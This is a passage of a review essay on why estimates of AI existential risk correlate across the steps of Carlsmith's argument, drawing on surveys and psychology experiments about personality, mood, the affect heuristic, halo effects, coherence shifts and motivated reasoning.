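We would expect a person who simply finds AI sinister to worry about biased algorithms and fake news as well as extinction. Critics of the extinction debate fear instead that talk of distant catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some read about its present harms or its benefits, and some read none. In two of the three experiments, participants rated what AI is capable of on a scale from 1 to 5. The headlines about existential threat raised ratings for existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points. They also raised ratings for present harms by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase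 was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The headlines therefore did not distract people, and they may have made AI look slightly worse in general. But a factor analysis put existential and present risks on separate factors, so participants were not answering every question from a single impression of AI. The two factors may still be correlated. The article does not report how strongly, so readers cannot tell from it whether people who worry more about extinction also worry more about present harms.

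*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) also found more than one group of worries. Experts and registered US voters rated 18 AI scenarios, and their severity ratings fell into four clusters, with correlations above 0.5 inside each. If one overall impression of AI drove the ratings, they should have formed a single large cluster, although a weaker impression could still link the four clusters.

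### Personality

If general outlook explains worry about AI, personality tests should predict who worries. The obvious trait to test is neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. Two recent studies correlated neuroticism and other traits with positive and negative attitudes toward AI. One is *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study from December 2025. The other, *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, covered 253 students in China.

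| Trait | Japan, positive attitudes | Japan, negative attitudes | China, positive attitudes | China, negative attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
| Openness to experience | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | −0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | −0.23 | −0.21 | 0.00 |

Anxious people in Japan liked AI slightly less. Anxious people in China apparently had fewer negative attitudes toward it, which would be hard to explain by general pessimism. But the Chinese results for openness and agreeableness on the same measure also run opposite to the Japanese ones. Some researchers score negative attitudes in reverse, so a high score means tolerance of AI's drawbacks. If the Chinese study did this, the results from the two countries agree on all three traits.

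Either way, the correlations are too weak for neuroticism to explain much. In factor analysis, if a trait correlates at 0.14 with each of two estimates and is the only thing connecting them, the estimates correlate at 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02. Even the strongest figure in the table, 0.37, would give a correlation of only 0.14. To produce the average correlation of 0.30 among Carlsmith's reviewers, a trait would have to correlate at about 0.55 with every step. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, so the true relationships are probably somewhat stronger, but they would need to be several times stronger to explain the reviewers' average.

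Optimism is less consistently related to fear of AI. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* reports a correlation of −0.46 between music students' anxiety about AI and their optimism about their careers. *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety* reports a correlation of −0.15 among physiotherapy students. Career optimism is also a poor measure of general outlook, because students who expect AI to take the available jobs have a specific reason to be pessimistic about their careers.

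Attitudes to risk may matter more than cheerfulness. *What governs attitudes towards AI* surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers, and found that general risk aversion and scepticism about technology were important influences on their views of AI. But risk aversion is a dislike of taking chances, and a cautious person can want strict rules for AI without thinking disaster is more likely than other people do.

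None of these studies tested forecasters or collected probability estimates for each step in an argument. They also measured lasting traits, so they provide no evidence about the passing moods that Carlsmith blamed for changes in his own estimate.

### Employers and careers

Researchers in industry seem as worried about extinction as those in universities. Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5 percent in both groups. Industry researchers were only slightly more hopeful, with a median estimate of 12.75 percent for extremely good outcomes, compared with 10 percent among university researchers.

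The 2024 survey of researchers had more mixed results. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share who named existential risk as their main worry was about the same in both sectors, at 3 percent. But researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. Almost none of them named environmental damage, compared with 2 percent at universities and research organisations. That result suits their employers, which run the data centres, but company researchers also named job losses and hype more often than university researchers did, and neither worry is good for business. Both surveys also treat industry as a single group, so they cannot show what staff at the leading AI laboratories think.

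In Field's survey, safety researchers differ from academics far more than industry staff do. Their jobs could bias them, since their work matters more if the danger is real, but the whole difference could also arise because worried people are more likely to choose safety research. For example, if 50 of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried, and a fifth of those 50 and 1 percent of the rest go into safety research, the field gains about ten people from each group. About half of safety researchers are then very worried, compared with 5 percent of all researchers, even though no one's job has changed their mind.

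Choosing to attend an event, a much smaller decision than choosing a career, can also select strongly for people worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers had answered 5 percent to a nearly identical question in 2023. The later date, the slightly different wording and the use of ranges for answers may explain some of the gap, but a good part of it probably comes from who decided to attend.

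Critics of the extinction debate also have a stake in it. Scholars who study bias or privacy compete with safety researchers for funding and attention, and the people who run surveys belong to one side or the other more often than readers could tell from their tables. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, paid for Grace and colleagues' survey, which asked for probabilities of extinction. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take part because many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in a department of science and technology studies, want policymakers to concentrate on present harms. They asked researchers what worried them most, allowing only one answer, and concluded from the 3 percent that the emphasis on existential risk needs correcting.

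These two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But each survey team asked a question whose answer was likely to suit them, and someone who read only one survey would get a very different idea of how worried the field is from someone who read only the other.

Differences that seem to reflect self-interest can also come from personal experience. In the same survey, 8 percent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of men. Women may worry more about bias because they have more to lose from it or because they have seen more of it. In a Pew Research Center survey, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 76 percent of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of US adults. The experts may be right about themselves, but if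 they also assume that AI will be good for everyone, they are making a separate judgment that a comfortable job could easily influence.

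## Experiments on mood, affect and the halo effect

Experimenters can change how people feel and then ask for their estimates. This helps test whether people think AI is dangerous because they dislike it or the other way around, which surveys cannot show.

### A sad story and a list of risks

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people short newspaper reports, some of them about one person's death from a cause such as leukaemia, fire or murder. The readers then estimated how many people die each year from each cause on a list. Reading about a death raised estimates across the list, whether or not a cause resembled the one in the story. Johnson and Tversky had expected the increase to be mainly in similar causes. A happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount. The study was among the most widely cited on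 emotion and risk when Lerner and Keltner reviewed research on emotion and judgment in *Beyond valence* (2000).

A report of a murder contains no information about heart attacks, so dependence between events cannot explain the result. If people arrive at a survey in different moods, the same process would make their estimates correlate, much as Heninger suspected. But mood would need a large effect to produce much correlation. If half of a group is gloomy and gloom raises every estimate by half a standard deviation, that alone would produce a correlation of only 0.06 between any two estimates. Gloom would have to raise estimates by 1.3 standard deviations to produce the 0.30 correlation found among Carlsmith's reviewers.

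Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, reported that people become more optimistic or pessimistic about probabilities when they mistake the source of their arousal. De Molière and Harris could not replicate the result in 2016, and their combined analysis favoured no effect.

### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner argued that comparing bad moods with good ones, as Johnson and Tversky did, is too crude, because two unpleasant emotions can affect judgment in opposite ways. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and controlled by circumstances, while anger comes with a sense that one knows what happened, that someone else is to blame, and that people can control events. Lerner and Keltner therefore predicted that fearful people would see more risk in new situations and angry people less, even when those situations had nothing to do with the original emotion.

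Their first study supported the prediction for people who are generally prone to fear or anger. In a second paper, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found the same contrast when they induced the emotions in an experiment. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* tested the idea on a representative sample of 973 Americans. Fear again raised risk estimates and anger lowered them. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 percent of that gap.

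Emotions may also affect estimates of some events more than others. According to *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, sadness makes saddening events seem more likely, and anger does the same for infuriating events. Someone furious with AI companies might therefore expect careless deployment but also think people will be able to stop the damage. A group with some angry and some frightened forecasters could show almost no correlation between steps, even though emotion was affecting everyone's answers.

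The largest replication gives this theory only partial support. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, surveyed 780 Americans about their usual emotions. Participants then compared their own chances of 23 events with those of others of their age and gender. The events included a heart attack, a stolen car, a good job offer and a doubled income. The table gives correlations with optimism, which for bad events means expecting to avoid them.

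| Usual emotion | Optimism about good events | Optimism about bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.06 | −0.28 |
| Fear | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Happiness | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Anger and fear both went with pessimism about bad events, which are the closest match to steps such as disempowerment. Over all 23 events, angry people were slightly less optimistic than others, with a correlation of −0.15. Anger went with optimism only when Lu and colleagues compared people with the same levels of fear and happiness, as the original studies had done. That adjustment matters a good deal because people prone to anger are usually prone to fear as well. The theory also implied that hopeful people would be pessimistic, because hope, like fear, comes with uncertainty and little sense of control, but they were optimistic. Chambers (2024) approved the replication for a peer-review service in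 *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, a fairly accurate title.

The replication measured people's lasting tendencies toward fear and anger but did not repeat the experiment that induced those emotions, so it cannot show that the emotions caused the estimates. For example, people who have had more misfortune may be more anxious and also right to expect more of it.

The same data show how easily estimates of separate misfortunes can correlate. Twelve of the 23 events were bad, and answers about them formed a scale with a reliability of 0.85. For a scale of k questions with an average correlation of r,

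reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

so the average correlation between two of the bad events was about 0.32. This is about as high as the average for Carlsmith's reviewers, although being sued has little to do with breaking a bone. Some pairs do share causes, such as gum disease and tooth decay, but most do not.

Fearfulness explains only a small part of this 0.32 correlation. It correlates at −0.36 with the whole scale, which implies about −0.22 with a typical event on it, so fear alone would make two events correlate at only about 0.05. Most of the correlation must come from something else, perhaps real differences in people's lives or a habit of choosing the same part of the response scale.

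Optimism about good events had no correlation with optimism about bad ones (−0.01). But participants' habits in choosing numbers could have hidden a general outlook, as they could have in Bao's survey. Someone who chooses low numbers for everything will look pessimistic about promotions and optimistic about heart attacks. The average participant did rate both good and bad events as less likely to happen to them than to others.

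### Liking a technology

People who think a technology is riskier than others do usually also think it is less beneficial. Yet the actual risks and benefits of technologies should be unrelated or rise together slightly, because some technologies are both useful and dangerous, and few are dangerous and useless, since governments tend to ban those. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked the pattern in people's judgments to whether they liked the technology. Those who liked it thought its risks were low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it thought the opposite.

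Alhakami, Slovic and others proposed that people use their feelings about a thing as a shortcut to judging it. They called this the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had to answer each question within 5.2 seconds, while a clock on the screen ran down. The others had no time limit.

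The correlation across people between an item's rated risk and its rated benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol the figures were −0.71 and 0.07, and for nuclear power −0.30 and −0.07. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference, because hurried answers are usually noisier, which should weaken correlations. Finucane and colleagues conclude that people with less time to think rely more on how they feel.

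The experiment was small, however, and a second comparison only approached statistical significance. Within each person's own ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The students without time pressure also answered quickly, taking about 127 seconds for the 23 risk ratings, or 5.5 seconds each, compared with 4.4 seconds for the hurried group. If the result across people is right, about one extra second per rating removed most of that correlation.

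In the second experiment, American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. One paragraph said that nuclear power had a good safety record and that the government supervised it closely. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph did not discuss benefits.

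Individual reactions varied more than the averages suggest. The paragraph moved the target rating in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). Three of the four kinds of paragraph had the predicted effect.

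| Paragraph said that | Rating it did not discuss | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Readers who learned that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits considerably lower but did not think it any riskier. If people based every judgment on how much they liked a technology, the paragraph about low benefits should have worked as well as the other three. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about low benefits may provoke little feeling, or that people know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous.

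They also stress that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings caused the changes. Someone asked how beneficial nuclear power is to society might reasonably subtract the harm from accidents and give a net figure. News of a good safety record should then raise the answer even if feelings played no part. People may also take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

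If the affect heuristic shapes these estimates, a forecaster who dislikes AI should think it less useful as well as more dangerous, and so give a lower probability that there are strong incentives to build it. Many shared-driver accounts do not predict this. But estimates of incentives and disempowerment correlated at 0.41 among Carlsmith's reviewers and at −0.14 among the superforecasters. Both samples are too small for much confidence in either figure, but neither shows the clear negative correlation that simple dislike would produce. Bao's survey of AI scientists also found almost no relationship between expected harm and expected benefit.

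### True and illusory halo

Finucane and colleagues compare their second experiment to a halo effect because in both, people's separate judgments become consistent with an overall impression. Psychologists have studied the halo effect for longer, mostly in ratings of people, and have had the same trouble interpreting correlations that researchers now have with AI forecasts.

Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). In army officers' ratings of their men, he found that physique correlated at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. He called such correlations "too high and too even". A strong body might help a soldier lead, but it is hard to see why it should be almost equally related to intelligence and to character.

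Similar correlations across all traits are some evidence of a halo, because an overall impression can affect every trait, whereas a real cause usually affects some more than others. The correlations in the estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers look very uneven, which seems to count against a halo, but with only nine reviewers the unevenness could be due to chance.

A later experiment showed that an impression can change judgments of an unchanged feature. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with a college lecturer who spoke English with a European accent. The lecturer was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found the lecturer's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students were unaware of this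 influence, and many who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that the accent and mannerisms had made them dislike the lecturer.

Outside such experiments, the features may really go together. In *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981), William Cooper separated true halo, the correlation among the traits themselves, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that raters add. If managers' ratings of their staff's diligence and skill correlate at 0.6, diligent staff may really be more skilled because they practise more, or the managers may rate the people they like highly on everything. Either explanation could produce the same correlation. Forecasters' estimates of alignment difficulty and disempowerment could also be correlated for either kind of reason. Since forecasters all judge the same future, the counterpart of true halo is a reasonable belief that raises or lowers both of a forecaster's estimates.

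Researchers tried several ways of separating the two kinds of halo:

- **Known performances.** They filmed actors working from scripts, so that they knew how good each performance was on each trait, and compared raters' correlations with the correct ones. This works only where someone can establish the right answers, and nobody can script the arrival of advanced AI.
- **Statistical adjustment.** They asked for an overall rating and removed its influence from the others. But a worker's overall rating is partly a summary of real strengths, so the adjustment removed true halo as well. Adjusting AI forecasts for a person's overall estimate of doom would have the same flaw, because that estimate should depend on the steps.
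- **Training.** They taught raters to avoid giving similar scores for every trait. In *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that such training reduced halo but also made the ratings less accurate. The raters had learned to spread out their scores, whether or not the person they were rating was equally good at everything.

Cooper also pointed to studies in which the raters with the most halo were the most accurate. If good workers tend to be good at most things, an overall impression helps a rater estimate skills they have barely observed. Similarly, a forecaster with a sound general view of AI might do better by letting it affect every step than by judging each step separately.

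In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Kevin Murphy, Robert Jako and Rebecca Anhalt concluded that much of the traditional view of halo error was wrong or doubtful. They concluded that it was not present in all ratings and did not always inflate correlations or do harm. They recommended that applied researchers stop using halo as an outcome measure, because nobody could reliably separate true from illusory halo. If this is difficult for ratings of workers, whose performance people can observe, then a correlation between estimates of an event that has not happened is even weaker evidence of a halo.

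### Forecasters who take weeks

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers who answered in seconds or minutes and had no reason to care whether they were right. The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked for four months, wrote down their reasons and could earn money for accuracy. If one extra second can reduce the influence of liking as much as Finucane and colleagues' first experiment suggests, we can infer little from that experiment about people who take weeks.

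A passing mood should matter least in such a setting. It can affect all six of a forecaster's answers when they give them in one sitting, as Carlsmith's remark about an estimate that moves with mood suggests. But someone who answers on five separate days and averages the results will usually do so in different moods. If those moods are independent, averaging cuts their contribution to the correlation across people to about a fifth. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* says that emotional bias is not inevitable even when feelings are strong, and Lerner and Keltner suggest that awareness of one's own thinking can weaken it. Superforecasters have more practice at that awareness than most people, and the average correlation between their estimates was close to zero.

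A lasting dislike of AI is harder to rule out, because it will be the same on all five days. More time may even strengthen its influence if people use the time to find arguments that fit their impression, as research on coherence shifts suggests. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this. The detailed arguments that made Heninger hesitate to blame a halo are not good evidence against one, because Nisbett and Wilson's students could also explain why they disliked the lecturer, and pointed to an accent that other students had found charming.

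## Experiments on motivated reasoning and reasoning toward a conclusion

People can adjust their estimates to fit a conclusion even when they have no feelings about it and nothing to gain from it. Psychologists have found this in people trying to decide a complicated case. Their main examples are invented trials, which, like Carlsmith's argument, have several separate claims that bear on one conclusion.

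### A verdict that changes the arguments

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 54 students to judge a lawsuit. A software company called Quest is suing an investor, Jack Smith, who posted a negative message about it online shortly before its share price collapsed. The two sides disagree about six points:

- whether the message was well founded
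- whether the message or bad management ruined the company
- whether Smith acted out of spite
- whether Smith broke a company rule
- whether the law should regulate speech on the internet
- whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

Before they heard about the case, the students answered similar questions about unrelated people and companies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the six points again. Holyoak and Simon analysed 48 of them, leaving out six who changed sides partway through. These students split 26 to 22 in Quest's favour, yet three-quarters chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale. The six points were rated from −5 to 5, with positive numbers favouring Quest. The average rating rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who sided with Quest and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among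 those who sided against it.

Six points form fifteen pairs, as Carlsmith's six steps do. The students' fifteen published correlations averaged 0.06 before the case and 0.42 after it. The average was 0.01 for the superforecasters and 0.30 for the reviewers, so reaching a verdict can by itself produce more correlation than the reviewers showed.

Some of the increase may be reasonable. The early questions were about different people, while the later ones were all about Smith, and a spiteful investor is more likely to post something unfounded. But the correlation also rose, from −0.30 to 0.53, between two unrelated points: whether bad management ruined Quest and whether the internet resembles a newspaper.

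Holyoak and Simon also checked whether the students were defending a verdict they had already given. They told some students to wait for a ruling in a related case before deciding, and collected their ratings while they waited. Nearly all of the shift had happened before these students gave a verdict. However, they had just said which way they were leaning, so they may have been defending that leaning.

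The students' memories shifted too. In a later experiment, those who sided with Smith gave an average initial rating of −0.34 but remembered it as −0.81. A forecaster who remembers judging each step before reaching a conclusion could therefore be mistaken, so asking people how they arrived at their numbers is a poor way to test Heninger's suspicion.

Later studies found similar coherence shifts in other cases. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (2004), Simon, Snow and Read report that people who changed their preferred verdict changed their view of the facts to match. Assigning people a verdict also strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* (2003), Read, Snow and Simon asked 334 people to judge a murder case. Even their general beliefs, such as how accurately witnesses identify people they have seen once or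 twice before, moved toward their verdicts. In a second study, 183 people judged whether a couple would stay together, and their views of the facts shifted but their general beliefs did not. Telling some of them that the task measured social intelligence, which should have made them think harder, did not change the shift.

### How six judgments could become one

Holyoak and Simon explain these shifts by constraint satisfaction, a process in which linked beliefs adjust to one another until they fit together. Beliefs strengthen those they support and weaken those they conflict with. This influence runs in both directions, so an argument makes a verdict more believable, and the verdict then makes every other argument for it more believable.

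In the computer simulation of the Quest case, the network's starting values represented weak, mostly unrelated opinions. An objection to regulating the internet was slightly stronger than the rest. After 50 rounds of adjustment, the values strongly favored a verdict for Smith and Smith's side of every disputed point.

Something similar could happen to a forecaster. Suppose someone's log-odds are higher than the average forecaster's by 2, 1 and 1 on three of Carlsmith's steps, the same on two and lower by 1 on the last. This person is 0.5 more pessimistic on average. If they then move each estimate halfway toward that overall impression, the differences become 1.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. They are now more pessimistic than the average forecaster about five steps instead of three.

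If every forecaster in a group does this, estimates that had no correlation become correlated. Let n be the number of steps and w the fraction of the distance that each estimate moves. If estimates of all the steps were equally spread out to begin with, the correlation between any two steps becomes

c / ((1 − w)² + c), where c = (1 − (1 − w)²) / n.

With six steps and w = 0.5, the correlation is 0.33, about the same as the reviewers' average. A correlation of this size can arise without a shared driver, a gloomy temperament or a stake in the answer.

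This simple model gives every pair of steps the same correlation. The reviewers' correlations were very uneven, but that could be chance. The superforecasters' results are harder to reconcile with the model, because their estimates for the same six steps were almost uncorrelated. Perhaps giving a separate percentage for each step helps people judge it separately. But percentages probably don't prevent coherence shifts completely, because *The Coherence Effect*, by Simon, Stenstrom and Read, includes probability judgments among the tasks in which researchers have found them.

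### When a conclusion can support its premises

Suppose a conclusion requires two unrelated claims to be true, and each claim has a 50 percent probability. The conclusion then has a 25 percent probability. If the first claim turns out to be true, the probability of the conclusion rises to 50 percent, but the probability of the second claim should stay at 50 percent. Someone who raises their estimate of the second claim because the conclusion now looks likelier is counting the same evidence twice.

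Reasoning backward from a conclusion makes sense when there is separate evidence for it. If a forecaster you trust puts the total risk far above your own estimate, you can reasonably raise your estimates for some steps without knowing which of them you had underestimated.

Forecasters can also reasonably let one step affect their estimate of another when the two share a cause. In the earlier example of hard and easy worlds, each true step was evidence that alignment is hard. That evidence should affect only the steps that depend on alignment. It gives little reason to change an estimate for Carlsmith's last step, which is largely a question of values, but a coherence shift would change that estimate too.

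People do seem to line up their moral and factual beliefs in this way. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, who calls this "belief overkill", cites a finding that people who think capital punishment is inherently immoral also tend to think it fails to deter crime, while those who think it is just tend to think it deters. An AI forecaster might similarly become surer that losing control would be terrible as they become surer that it will happen. Among the superforecasters, estimates of disempowerment and catastrophe were the most correlated pair, at 0.40, but this could easily be chance.

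Holyoak and Simon tried to show experimentally that shifts spread to points they should not affect. In another version of the Quest case, they told half of the students that Smith had a history of honest concern for companies and the other half that he had a history of harming and libelling them. In the first group, 28 percent decided for Quest, and in the second, 78 percent did. Students who read about the dishonest Smith also became more convinced that his message was unfounded, which is sensible, since people with a record of libel deserve less trust.

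The newspaper comparison and the regulation of speech are the more informative points, because Smith's character should not affect either. Opinions on both moved in the predicted direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. A statistical model of spreading coherence fit the answers better than models in which Smith's credibility directly affected several points. Overall, the experiments show clearly that people's judgments come to fit their conclusions, but it is less certain how much of that is a mistake.

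### Wanting something to be true

In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon and colleagues also changed which outcome participants wanted in a case, and the participants' judgments again became more consistent with one another. A motive might therefore start a coherence shift, as the slight objection to internet regulation did in the simulation.

In a classic review of motivated reasoning, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) collected many experiments in which people reached conclusions that suited them. For example, people thought a test more valid if they had done well on it, and were less convinced by a research claim if it implied bad news for them. But Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a reasonable justification for it. AI risk has few settled facts and many plausible arguments, so a motivated person on either side should have little trouble finding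 a justification.

Forecasts may be less vulnerable to motivated reasoning than other judgments. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that people making predictions often know that events will show whether they were right, and may fear embarrassment or disappointment. That fear is a weak restraint on a forecast about 2100. Weak restraint would fit the tournament's extreme long-range forecasts, although honest differences in worldview could also produce them.

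Krizan and Windschitl reviewed experiments on whether wanting an event makes people think it more likely. In 1932, 93 percent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the presidency, and 73 percent of Herbert Hoover's expected Hoover to win. Surveys like this cannot settle the question, because people may also come to prefer the candidate they expect to win. The review therefore includes only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable the outcome was.

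Many of these experiments used packs of cards. In a 1951 experiment, children who knew how many picture cards were in a pack said whether they expected to draw one. When a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected a picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Adults showed a much smaller effect. Across the experiments, the result depended on the question participants were asked.

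| Type of event | Question | Groups studied | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Will it happen? | 12 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | How likely is it? | 9 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and similar events | How likely is it? | 5 | 0.20 standard deviations |

Multiplying the odds by 2.26 raises an even chance of predicting the event to 69 percent. But in games of chance, the effect disappeared when people gave a likelihood instead of a prediction. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people are often realistic about an event's likelihood, but guess in the direction they hope for when they must give a definite answer. If so, asking "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" should invite more wishful thinking than asking for a percentage.

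The comparison with AI is imperfect, because someone who knows that half the cards are marked can answer 50 percent whatever they want to happen, while nobody can look up the probability that AI systems will disempower humanity. So a percentage for one of Carlsmith's steps may be more of a guess than a percentage for a card is. The contests are a better comparison, but their results varied widely. In a dart-throwing game, people rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy subjects and too pessimistic on hard ones, even though they would earn more if the teammate won.

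Experience and rewards for accuracy do not necessarily remove the bias. Massey et al. (2011) paid American football fans for accurate predictions throughout a season, and the fans remained too optimistic about their favourite teams. Massey and colleagues note that people can use information both to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones and to justify the prediction they prefer. Forecasters who have read hundreds of pages about AI may have become better at both.

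As with mood, a small effect on each estimate produces very little correlation. If half of a group wants catastrophe to be unlikely, and this lowers all of their estimates by 0.20 standard deviations, the correlation between any two steps is 0.01. Motives could explain the reviewers' correlation of 0.30 only if they were far stronger than in these experiments. They may be stronger among AI forecasters, some of whom have careers that depend on the answer, whereas most participants in the experiments could win only a few dollars, points or a lottery ticket.

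### Different beliefs that look like different motives

Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning comes from politics, where people tend to find a study more convincing if it supports their side. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the usual experiments often cannot show that political motives cause this. People on opposite sides also start with different beliefs about the facts, and someone who only wants the truth has good reason to doubt a surprising result.

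The optimist and the pessimist from the earlier example illustrate the problem. The optimist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard, and the pessimist thinks there is an 80 percent chance. Both read a study that concludes alignment is easy. Before reading it, each thought there was a 50 percent chance that the study was sound. Suppose a sound study always gets the right answer, and a flawed one is equally likely to give either answer.

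| Belief | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard, before reading | 20% | 80% |
| The study is sound, before reading | 50% | 50% |
| The study is sound, after reading | 62% | 29% |
| Alignment is hard, after reading | 8% | 57% |

The pessimist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is easy, so a sound study would have a 20 percent chance of reporting that it is. A flawed study would report that result half the time. Since the study was equally likely to be sound or flawed, the chance that it is sound is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29 percent. For the optimist, it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62 percent.

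An experimenter who asked only about the study's quality would see the optimist praise welcome evidence and the pessimist dismiss unwelcome evidence. If the study had concluded that alignment is hard, the pessimist would have praised it and the optimist would have dismissed it. Yet both want only the right answer and follow the same rule.

Their beliefs about alignment provide a better test. The study divides both people's odds that alignment is hard by three, from 4 to 1.33 for the pessimist and from 0.25 to 0.083 for the optimist. A pessimist who was protecting a conclusion would lower their odds by a smaller factor. Researchers should therefore record people's beliefs before and after they see the evidence, and compare the changes in their odds.

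Even this test fails if people trust the source to different degrees. If the pessimist had given the study only a 20 percent chance of being sound, perhaps because an AI company had paid for it, the odds would have fallen by a factor of 1.5 instead of three. That distrust could come from a motive or from experience with company research. A motive could also have shaped the pessimist's original 80 percent years earlier, even if their reasoning since has been faultless. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still treats the role of prior beliefs as an open question.

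Tappin and colleagues' objection applies to accusations of motivated reasoning against both sides of the AI debate. When a worried researcher dismisses a reassuring result, or an unworried one dismisses an alarming result, they may be responding sensibly to a claim that conflicts with most of what they believe.

### What forecasters might want

Different motives should distort different steps. The table gives the most natural predictions, which none of these experiments tested on AI forecasters.

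| What the forecaster wants | Steps they should overestimate | Steps they should underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Their family to be safe | None | Whichever is easiest to doubt |
| An AI company to succeed | Timelines and incentives | Alignment difficulty or a later step |
| Their public warning to prove right | All | None |
| Their career in AI safety to be worthwhile | Alignment difficulty and high-impact failures | Disempowerment, if they want to believe that safety work can succeed |
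| Their public criticism of AI hype to prove right | None | Timelines and incentives |

One person can have several of these motives. Somebody who has spent years warning about AI may want to be proved right, but presumably does not want their children to die, and it is hard to say in advance which wish will influence their estimates more.

A forecaster's estimates can also match one of these patterns when the forecaster doesn't have the motive behind it. The superforecasters gave high estimates for timelines and incentives and low ones for high-impact failures and disempowerment. An investor in an AI company would be glad to believe this combination, but the superforecasters had no obvious stake of that kind.

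Because the step probabilities are multiplied, optimists and pessimists with similarly strong motives can produce different patterns of estimates. If all six steps have an 80 percent probability, the overall probability is 26 percent. A person who wants a low result can cut a single step to 5 percent and get 1.6 percent. Raising a single step to 100 percent brings the result only to 33 percent, so a person who wants a high result has to raise nearly all of them. Motivated optimists might therefore each doubt a different step, which would produce little correlation, while motivated pessimists would give high estimates throughout.

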